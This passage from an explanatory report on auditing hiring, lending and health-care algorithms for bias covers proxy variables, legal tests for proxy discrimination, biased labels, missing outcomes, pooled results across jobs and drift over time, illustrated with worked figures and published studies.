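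The last test is to remove an input and retrain the model. Suppose the lender deletes the postcode but still records which branch each applicant uses, and 90% of people in both groups use the branch in their own postcode. The retrained model approves 70% of applicants at the first branch and 40% at the second. About 74% of group A and 26% of group B use the first branch, so their approval rates become 62.2% and 47.8%. The impact ratio rises only from 0.72 to 0.77.

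If the auditor had instead given everyone the same postcode in the existing model, the gap would have vanished. Tschantz explains that altering the input to a fixed model shows whether that model's use of the postcode causes the disparity, whereas retraining shows whether the disparity depends on the learning software having the postcode available. A client deciding whether to delete an input needs the retraining result. Getting it usually requires the provider's cooperation, because an outside auditor rarely has the means to retrain the model.

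Removing a proxy can also make predictions worse. Sharma tested a model that predicts income from a 2018 census survey of California. At B = 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race". People in that category made up about 12% of the overall group but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education slightly reduced the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, from 0.896 to 0.887. Yet most people would regard education as a legitimate predictor of income.

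### Dialect, schools and hobbies

Language models read whole documents, so almost any detail can act as a proxy. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the details that remain in a CV after an employer removes the name. They wrote a neutral CV for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each CV, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one sex and one of four ethnic groups.

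One of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. The results for sex show how weak signals add up. The table gives the model's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when there are none.

| Details on the CV | F1 score for identifying sex |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Plus activities | 0.77 |
| Plus volunteering | 0.86 |
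| Plus hobbies | 0.98 |

The added details also affected decisions. When models chose between a CV with these details and the neutral CV, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Versions suggesting a Chinese man ranked highest most often, and those suggesting Indian or Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. Asking the models for a short explanation before they decided did not reliably reduce the gaps.

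Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details and warn that their results are not estimates of real discrimination. Some details might also be relevant to the job, since membership of a robotics club could indicate technical interest. But when the researchers varied only the language listed, for jobs with no language requirement, the version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models.

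Like a name, a college can signal an applicant's race, but it also signals prestige and region. Karvonen and Marks added one line about an alumni network to anonymised CVs, naming either a historically Black college such as Howard University or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. To check whether race mattered, they used separate synthetic data to find an internal pattern that a model uses to represent race, then suppressed it. The bias fell significantly, which is good evidence that race explained at least part of it.

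Dialect can reveal race even in a text with no biographical details. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models produced fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a text mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it. One possible source of this bias is the reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. According to the same paper, reward models are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often score mainstream English higher.

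Bias may also depend on how an employer uses the model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models directly compared texts in different dialects. However, the study measured which stereotypes models associated with a text and left the effect on real decisions to future work. Not every study finds a gap in decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender for any model it tested.

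### When a proxy is a justified predictor

A monitoring service can detect a disparity and, with enough access, identify which inputs produce it, but it cannot determine from those figures whether the lender should stop using those inputs. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell gene. The result is associated with race, but a doctor uses it because it predicts sickle-cell anaemia, and it would be odd to call that racial discrimination.

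Repayment records would help in assessing the lender's use of postcode. If applicants with the same income and debts repay equally often in both postcodes, the lender has little reason to treat them differently. If those in the second postcode repay less often, postcode is useful for predicting repayment, but using it may still be unfair or unlawful. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

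Weerts and colleagues describe a definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which an input is a forbidden proxy if it predicts the outcome because of a causal link between the protected attribute and the outcome. Suppose an insurer has no genetic data but knows who belongs to a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts medical costs because members are more likely to carry the Huntington's mutation, which causes those costs, so membership is a proxy for the mutation.

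Now suppose a hiring tool rewards a wide vocabulary, and education both widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. The tool will disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts qualifications through education, not religion. Under this definition, vocabulary is not a forbidden proxy, though the disadvantage may still be unlawful on other grounds.

Critics object that causal accounts treat race or sex as something that could be changed while the rest of a person's life stayed the same, an experiment nobody can run. Race as a social category also consists partly of where people live and how others treat them, so separating it from these things may leave nothing meaningful to test. Defenders reply that a causal account requires auditors to state which cause they mean, whether a narrow characteristic or a large social structure, so that others can challenge it.

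That reply defends causal diagrams as a way to set out an argument, but not as a measurement. The lender's approval figures would look the same whether repayment was lower in the second postcode because a factory had closed or because employers there refused to hire group B. An auditor should therefore present the diagram as an assumption. Experiments inside a model, like Karvonen and Marks's, avoid part of the objection because they change the model's representation of race rather than anyone's actual race. They show whether the model uses race, but not why race and the outcome are related in the world.

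### What the law forbids

EU and UK law forbid direct discrimination, which includes decisions based on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. The decision-maker generally cannot defend such a decision by showing the criterion was useful. UK courts require an exact correspondence, meaning everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could lose out, so the policy was direct discrimination.

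The lender's postcode would not meet this test. If the two groups are the same size, a fifth of the people in the second postcode belong to group A. The EU court has been more flexible, and has held that a workplace ban on large religious or political symbols can be direct discrimination even though some people wear them for political reasons. But it has also held that country of birth alone is not enough to establish ethnic origin.

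An input can single out a group almost perfectly and still fall outside the UK test, which requires exact correspondence. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement suits explicit rules, such as pension ages, better than links that arise from social conditions, which a model is likely to learn. The argument for a narrow test is that the ban allows no defence, so a broad one would outlaw every input that differs between groups. People can still challenge weaker proxies as indirect discrimination, where the decision-maker has to justify them.

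That reply is convincing only where the second route is available, and US credit law has just narrowed it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to stop recognising claims based on unequal effects. Under the new wording, quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristics. The opening example alone would not establish that intention, since the model may have learned to use the postcode without anyone at the lender wanting it to.

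Opponents told the CFPB that liability for effects matters more as lenders adopt AI. The bureau replied that the statute refers to discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and contains no language about effects. It also worried that lenders afraid of liability might start considering race to improve their figures. The bureau did not explain in either argument how a test of intent would catch a proxy that a model found by itself.

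The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-lending groups have challenged it in a federal court in Washington, where written arguments run until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. NCLC notes that mortgage applicants can still bring claims about discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, and that some states allow such claims for other loans.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) says that the US has no clear general test for proxies and suggests that lawmakers cap the total proxy power of a model's variables. Such a cap would address combinations of weak signals, which a list of banned inputs cannot. But a model with many inputs could easily exceed the cap without using them to discriminate, so the cap would need to be combined with a test of how the model uses its inputs.

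States have chosen simpler rules for employers. California defines a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one, according to DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026), which leaves auditors to decide how strong the correlation must be. Illinois has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes since January 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL HB3773*. An auditor can easily check whether a model receives zip codes, but an employer could replace them with a close substitute, as the lender did with its branches. The Illinois law also prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so the substitute could still be unlawful.

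## Biases hidden by wrong labels, missing outcomes and averaging

The lender in the previous section had a visible gap in its approval rates, which an auditor could find and trace to the postcode. Other biases don't show up in the usual measures. The records may contain the wrong outcome, or outcomes for only some people, and an average over many jobs can hide bias in individual jobs.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

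Error rates and calibration compare a model's predictions with the label (the recorded outcome), so they cannot reveal a fault in the label itself.

The labels for the supermarket chain's tool were managers' ratings of 1,000 past employees. The managers marked 60% of group A and 40% of group B as good hires. Suppose that 60% of both groups were in fact good at the job, but managers overlooked a third of the good employees in group B, labelling only 80 of the 120 as good hires. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly makes no recorded errors in either group, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration. Yet it rejects 40 of group B's 120 good employees and none of group A's 480.

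The selection rates in this example still differ, so a monthly count would reveal the gap, although the employer could then use the false labels to defend it. In a well-known case from US health care, even the selection rates showed no sign of bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that chooses patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

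The software did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

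The bias came from using cost as the label. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, and distrust of the health system.

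An auditor who looked only at selection rates and applied the four-fifths rule would have found bias against white patients, although the software was biased against Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those put forward automatically, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. This gives an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the list rose to 46.5%.

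They could find the problem because they had health records as well as insurance claims. They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
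| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A health system could defend any of these labels, and choosing the last instead of the first nearly doubles the Black share. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. At a given score, the new label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

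A second measure can have its own faults. A doctor has to diagnose a chronic condition before it enters the records, so a count of diagnoses probably still understates illness among people who seldom see a doctor. The supermarket chain could check its managers' ratings against sales figures, but employees whom managers put on quiet shifts will sell less. Agreement between several measures with different weaknesses is better evidence than any one of them.

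Past decisions make risky labels because they can depend on things that nobody recorded. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) describes a hypothetical recruiter who favours smartly dressed candidates and gives dress more weight when the candidate is a woman. The records do not mention clothes, so a model trained on the recruiter's decisions will probably attribute the effect to recorded details that indicate a candidate's sex.

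### People whose outcomes nobody learns

The hospital had health records for patients whether or not they entered the programme. An employer usually learns how well people do a job only if it hires them, and a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

The first section's table of 400 applicants included the ability of everyone the chain turned away. Suppose instead that the chain hires everyone it invites and learns only about them. It finds that 80 of the 100 people invited from group A are able, and 40 of the 70 from group B. Among the 100 people it rejected from group A and the 130 from group B, any number could be able. The share of able applicants who received an invitation could therefore be anywhere in these ranges:

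Group A: from 80 / (80 + 100) ≈ 44% to 100%

Group B: from 40 / (40 + 130) ≈ 24% to 100%

The true figure is 80% in both groups, but the same records would also fit a large gap in either direction. An auditor with data only on hires can calculate precision, but not the error rates needed to check for equal opportunity and equalised odds.

The most reliable remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random. If the chain hired 50 of them from each group, it should find about 10 able people from group A and 4 from group B. Scaling these counts up to all the rejected applicants gives estimates near the true 80% for both groups, with a margin of error of about 6 points for group A and 12 for group B. The chain would also have hired about 86 people who could not do the job. A lender can reduce the cost by approving a few random applicants just below its cut-off, but it then learns nothing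 about applicants far below it.

Other remedies are cheaper and depend on stronger assumptions:

- **Outcomes elsewhere.** Some people refused by one lender borrow from another, and credit records may show whether they repaid. Those who found another lender may be better risks than those who did not, and their loans may have had different terms.
- **Strict and lenient decision-makers.** If an employer assigns applications to recruiters at random, the people hired by lenient recruiters show how some of those rejected by strict ones would have done. This does not help with applicants whom every recruiter would reject, or when one tool makes all the decisions.
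- **Prediction.** Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes from accepted applicants with similar records, a practice known as reject inference. It fails if the original decisions used relevant information that is not in the records. An auditor cannot check this without outcomes for at least some rejected people.

An auditor can also report the full range of possible error rates, as in the calculation above. The range may be too wide to act on, but a single figure based on hires alone would look more certain than it is.

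### Averages across jobs

A company that screens applicants for many employers can pass an audit of its combined results while failing at individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the two patterns can cancel out completely:

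| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling jobs can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% from each group for another. If 150 people from group A apply for the first job and 50 for the second, while 50 people from group B apply for the first and 150 for the second, the pooled selection rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B. The impact ratio is then 0.60.

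In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pooling in real decisions. Their data came from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The label therefore depends heavily on which employees the client chose.

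The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information but could not veto the findings. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Earlier work by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

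The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough people of known race. Of these, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact, and 82 (10.6%) still did after correction for multiple tests. The corrected figures for the four main groups were:

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
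|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 0.5% | 0.8% |

For Black applicants, the share of applications affected is much larger than the share of positions affected because some of those positions attracted many applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

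Chance probably does not explain the result as a whole. The test compares each group with the group that had the highest rate at that position. If that rate was high by luck, other groups can appear disadvantaged, and the correction does not remove this effect. It might explain some of the few positions with adverse impact against Hispanic or white applicants, but it is unlikely to explain all 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants.

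Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions probably cancelled out less than in the warehouse and finance example. The pooled ratio probably looked acceptable mainly because most positions had smaller gaps. Grouping positions by occupation hid the problem almost as well, revealing adverse impact only for Black and Asian applicants for architecture and engineering jobs, whose ratios were 0.65 and 0.79, respectively.

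Averages by race or sex alone can also hide disparities. Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Black women were compared with the most successful of eight groups instead of with men. That is a higher standard, but it seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

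Testing each position separately gives uncertain results, or none, for positions with few applicants. An auditor can gain precision by calculating the gap between groups within each position and then averaging the gaps, as the Mantel-Haenszel test does. This prevents a false gap caused by groups applying for different jobs, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out, so the auditor also needs to report results for individual positions, at least those with many applicants.

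Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact by position and note that New York City's guidance appears to do the opposite. The guidance's worked example combines a vendor's data from different positions and employers. An audit that follows this example could miss disparities like those at pymetrics.

### Why an earlier audit gave pymetrics a pass

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited the same company in 2020 and concluded in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that it passed. The audit's funding and co-authorship prompted the open letter described in the first section. The company paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University before the auditors delivered their findings.

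They asked whether pymetrics really tested its models against the four-fifths rule before launch, as it said it did. They had the source code, one blank template for building a model and seven completed ones, of which one came with its data. They found that:

- the code calculated the impact ratio correctly for seven groups defined by race or sex, and did not use race or sex as an input;
- they could not get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data on a client's employees;
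- a careless or dishonest employee could in principle skip the test, but had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second employee then reviewed;
- some groups had more missing game results than others, but the way pymetrics filled the gaps did not change whether the model they tested met the four-fifths rule at normal cut-offs.

These findings can all be correct even if there was adverse impact at 82 positions. Before launch, pymetrics tested each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each protected group. Most of them had applied for other jobs. If the people who apply for a particular finance job play the games differently from this reference group, a model can pass the test and still have adverse impact on those applicants. The company also used different cut-offs, testing its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles,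 whereas Bommasani and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Neither study establishes how much each difference contributed.

Wilson and colleagues said they could not directly audit whether the reference group resembled real applicants. They took some reassurance from pymetrics' statement that it rechecked deployed models against actual applicants and replaced those that failed. But their audit did not cover that recheck, which was the part of pymetrics' process closest to continuous monitoring. They had also agreed in advance not to test combinations of race and sex, or whether the games predict job performance.

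The verdict was reasonable for the question they asked, and they stated these limits.

### Gaps in the new data

In the later study, race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, since positions with too few people of known race are left out of the analysis. It may also distort the ratios, depending on whose race is missing. That risk is smaller than with the supermarket chain's questionnaire, because pymetrics asked for race straight after the games, before applicants could know the result.

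Employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask for this information, which may explain why the company had reported a response rate above 75% to the earlier auditors. If so, much of the information is missing because some employers declined to collect any of it, and the results may not apply to those employers.

The legal significance is also uncertain. The researchers applied a US standard, but only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave no country. They had no independent measure of who could do the jobs, so they could not judge whether an employer could justify its model or had a less discriminatory alternative. The findings also may not hold for companies that screen applicants using résumés instead of games. The gaps in the recommendations are still enough to justify an investigation.

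### The same person rejected everywhere

An auditor working for one employer can see that a tool rejected an applicant, but not whether related tools rejected the same person at other employers. Such repeated rejections could easily happen with pymetrics, because applicants could play its games only once every 330 days and the company reused their results for each new application. One bad session could therefore affect a person's applications for almost a year. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, although few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

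Bommasani and colleagues compared how often people received no recommendations with how often this would happen if each position decided independently. The overall rejection rate was 41.8%, so for someone who applied to four positions a rough estimate is:

0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

The actual figure was 10%. The researchers' own calculation, which used each position's rejection rate, also gave fewer complete rejections than they observed, whatever the number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. That is only about 20 people, since 522 applied to exactly ten and 84% of all applicants applied just once. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people.

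It is harder to tell whether sharing a vendor causes the excess, because employers that shared no vendor but judged applicants well would also tend to reject the same weaker ones. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where complete rejections were about as common as statistical independence predicts. But those applications were designed to be similarly appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would make employers agree. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the vendor is responsible, and the researchers acknowledge that without data on applicants' quality they cannot say whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well.

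A simulation gives better evidence that these people were suitable for some jobs. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, and at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions linked by shared applicants to those they had originally applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

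To detect this pattern, an auditor needs a common identifier for each applicant across employers. A vendor may have one, as pymetrics did, but linking records from different vendors would be harder and would raise privacy concerns. The people rejected everywhere may also not share a protected attribute, and then even a perfect comparison of groups would not find them.

### Before the application and after the score

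An impact ratio counts only the people who apply. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women near the supermarket chain's shops want this kind of work, but only 40 of the women apply, compared with 200 of the men, because the chain has a reputation for rejecting women. If the tool invites half of each group of applicants, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though 10% of the men who want the work are invited and only 2% of the women are.

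The women who apply despite the reputation may also be stronger candidates. If 100 of the 200 men and 30 of the 40 women are able, and the tool picks able people first, it invites every able man but rejects 10 able women. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a similar fictional company that keeps acceptance rates equal while holding women to a higher standard. A model trained on that company's decisions could learn the higher standard without producing a gap in selection rates.

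They propose comparing the people in a company's data with the surrounding population. Two of the three work for Eticas, which sells such audits, but the argument is sound, though limited. The comparison would show that women are missing from the chain's applicants, but not whether the cause is its reputation, working hours or advertising. Upturn (2018), a US research and advocacy group, pointed out that automated predictions can steer job advertisements towards particular groups before anyone applies. An auditor would need records of who saw the advertisements and an estimate of how many qualified people in each group were looking for such work.

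People can also introduce a disparity after the tool has made its recommendations. If a tool recommends 100 of 200 applicants from each group, and recruiters then interview 80 of the recommended applicants from group A and 50 from group B, the tool's impact ratio is 1.0 but the ratio for interviews is 0.63. Bommasani and colleagues did not have employers' final decisions. They cite earlier research in which people's use of algorithmic recommendations sometimes improved hiring and sometimes made it more discriminatory.

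Human review may also fail to correct a bias the tool introduces. In the hospital study, doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. An employer or hospital that relies on human review as a safeguard should therefore have its auditor compare final decisions with the tool's recommendations.

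In the following table, "outputs" means the tool's scores or decisions together with each person's group.

| Kind of bias | Do outputs alone reveal it? | What further data would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lower selection rate for a large group at one position | Yes | Applicants' qualifications, to help explain the gap |
| Different treatment of otherwise identical applicants | Not reliably | Paired test applications |
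| Proxy variable | They show a resulting gap, but not its source | The model's inputs, and access to test or retrain it |
| Wrong label | No, and the gap may appear reversed | A second, independent measure of the outcome |
| Unequal error rates among applicants | No | Outcomes for accepted people and a random sample of rejected ones |
| Disparity at some positions only | Only if the auditor separates positions | The position for each decision, and enough applicants at each |
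| Disparity affecting a combination of groups | Only if the auditor combines attributes | Both attributes for each person, and enough people in each combination |
| Rejection of the same person by many employers | No | A common applicant identifier across employers |
| People deterred from applying | No | Advertisement records and estimates of qualified jobseekers |
| Human decisions after the score | No | Final decisions, linked to the tool's recommendations |

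## How drift and model replacement make audit results expire

Even an auditor with all the data listed in the previous section's table can describe a tool only for the period those data cover. If the applicants, the job or the model later change, new gaps can appear and gaps the audit found can close.

### Three kinds of dataset drift

Dataset drift is a change over time in the people a system handles, in their outcomes, or in the relation between the two. The table gives an example of each at the supermarket chain.

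| Kind of drift | Example | What a monitor sees at once | What it sees only when outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different people apply | A campaign brings in school-leavers | The new mix of applicants, and any change in selection rates | Whether the tool makes more mistakes about them |
| Prior probability shift: a group's base rate changes | Better training courses mean that more of group B can do the job | Any change in selection rates | That the base rate has changed |
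| Concept drift: the same application predicts a different outcome | Self-service checkouts make experience on a till less useful | Nothing | The extra mistakes |

Several kinds of drift often occur together. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, note that sudden changes in patients and their symptoms early in the coronavirus pandemic raised the number of alerts from a sepsis model by 43% and led to its temporary shutdown. That drift was easy to notice, but concept drift can go unnoticed for months because the tool's inputs and decisions look the same as before while its mistakes increase.

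### A gap that appears without any change to the tool

Suppose the chain's tool invites 60% of applicants with shop experience and 30% of those without, whichever group they belong to. At first, half of each group has experience, so the tool invites 45% of both groups and the impact ratio is 1. Then the campaign among school-leavers changes group B's mix to 10% with experience and 90% without. Group B's selection rate becomes:

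0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%

The impact ratio falls to 0.33 / 0.45 ≈ 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule, although the tool has not changed. Nobody had reason to challenge the preference for experience while it affected both groups equally, but the chain may now be legally required to show that experience matters for the job.

An auditor who sees the ratio fall needs to know whether the applicants changed or the tool's treatment of them did. The change in a group's selection rate splits into two parts, each added up over the types of applicant:

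Mix: (new share − old share) × old selection rate

Treatment: new share × (new selection rate − old selection rate)

Suppose the provider also releases a new version, which lowers the rate for group B's inexperienced applicants from 30% to 25%. Group B's overall rate is then 28.5%, a fall of 16.5 points from the original 45%. The change in mix accounts for 12 points (0.4 × 60 − 0.4 × 30) and the change in treatment for 4.5 (0.9 × 5). This split depends on the order of calculation. If the auditor applies the new rates to the old mix first, treatment accounts for 2.5 points and the mix for 14, so a report should state which order it uses.

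If the auditor can query both versions of the tool, it can check more directly by scoring the same stored applications with each. Any difference in the scores must then come from the tool. If the scores are identical but the live selection rate for inexperienced applicants has still fallen, the category is probably too broad. It might have contained mostly career changers before the campaign and mostly school-leavers after it.

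Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, apply the same split to a model's accuracy and search for the subgroups that suffer most from either part. They tested a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, trained at an academic hospital and then used at a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the patients. The analysis identified one input, the number of emergency visits, as an explanation for both parts. The two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, the change in mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Apparent drift can therefore be a fault in the data feed, which is much easier to fix than a model.

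### What an auditor can infer before outcomes arrive

A change in base rates affects the fairness measures differently, as Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, show. They assume that able applicants in a group look the same as before, and so do those who are not able, but that the proportions of the two have changed. The tool's error rates then stay the same, so a tool that satisfied equalised odds still does. Its selection rate does change, because:

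selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

The tool in the first section invited 80% of able applicants and 20% of the others. Because 25% of group B was able, the group's selection rate was 35%. If the able share rises to 40%, the selection rate rises to 44%. Group A's rate is still 50%, so the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.88, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule it previously failed. Precision in group B also rises, from 57% to 73%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a tool with any predictive value cannot have equal selection rates both before and after such a shift, unless the changes in the two groups balance exactly.

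The formula also works in reverse. An auditor who trusts the old error rates can estimate the new base rate without waiting for performance reviews:

p = (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40

The estimate can be wrong if its assumption is false. Suppose that only 25% of group B is able, as before, but that the other applicants have learned to write more convincing applications, so the tool now invites 32% of them instead of 20%. The selection rate is again 44% (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.32). The tool now makes 60% more mistaken invitations in group B, but the auditor cannot tell from the selection rate which explanation is right. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), impossibility theorems limit all attempts to estimate performance and fairness without recorded outcomes. Such an estimate is useful as an early warning, but the auditor still has to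 check it against outcomes later.

### Why general drift alarms miss harm to small groups

Most drift alarms monitor a model's accuracy, or the distribution of its inputs, across the whole population. A group that makes up 2% of the population can lower overall accuracy by at most 2 points, even if the model becomes wrong about every member. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) simulated this case in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*. Accuracy in the group dropped to zero, and overall accuracy fell by about 2%.

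They then tested four common detectors on artificial loan data. For each group size they ran 100 experiments, half with drift in one randomly chosen group and half without drift, and each experiment used 200 batches of 1,000 cases. All four detectors were nearly perfect when the affected group made up about 10% of the data or more. None was satisfactory for much smaller groups, because they missed the drift, though they did not raise more false alarms.

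General tests of whether two datasets differ can also miss a change confined to one subgroup. Singh and colleagues simulated such a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, with 8,000 cases from each period. Two standard tests detected it 6% and 26% of the time, while the researchers' own test, which searches for badly affected subgroups, detected it 56% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to monitor each group separately. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lists every sufficiently common combination of characteristics in the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. It then compares the model's recent performance on each combination with its performance in a reference period. The method needs a steady supply of outcomes, so it suits online advertising better than hiring. It also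 reports drift if any combination crosses the threshold, so it needs the protection against false alarms described earlier.

Some monitors look for bias by tracking explanations of a model's decisions, which score how much each input contributed. *FMMO* (2026) reports experiments in which a widely used explanation method gave largely stable results while the false positive rate for a protected group rose substantially. Age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the drift. A client who received only the monthly ranking of inputs would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

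### Ten years of predictions about surgery

Researchers use the term fairness drift when a model's performance changes differently in different groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* used this definition and raised the question of when such a change would justify pausing a tool. Davis and colleagues have since measured fairness drift using data on 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models did not use race as an input.

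The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but the decline was steeper for Black patients and the gap widened. In the 2013 test data, the model had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients, so an audit at launch would not have shown which way the gap would later grow. Other gaps stayed stable, including that of the readmission model, which lost accuracy at a similar rate for both races.

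The researchers also ran a second set of models, which software recalibrated whenever predictions for the whole population had drifted too far from actual outcomes. The software recalibrated the readmission model six times, the pneumonia model four times and the death model twice. Without recalibration, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Recalibration returned the gap to roughly its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no detectable difference for pneumonia.

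The original pneumonia model's calibration, by contrast, got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model helped men more than women, which reopened the gap. Men had about 91% of the operations, so an update optimized for overall performance will mostly fit men. A monitor that reported only the size of the gap would have shown the decline for men as an improvement and the update as a setback, so it should also report calibration for each group.

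Singh and colleagues found a similar side effect when they moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its overall AUC from 69 to 73, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the retrained model scored only 42 in one subgroup. An update limited to the people and inputs most affected by the shift scored 66 in that subgroup and 75 overall. The subgroup results have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

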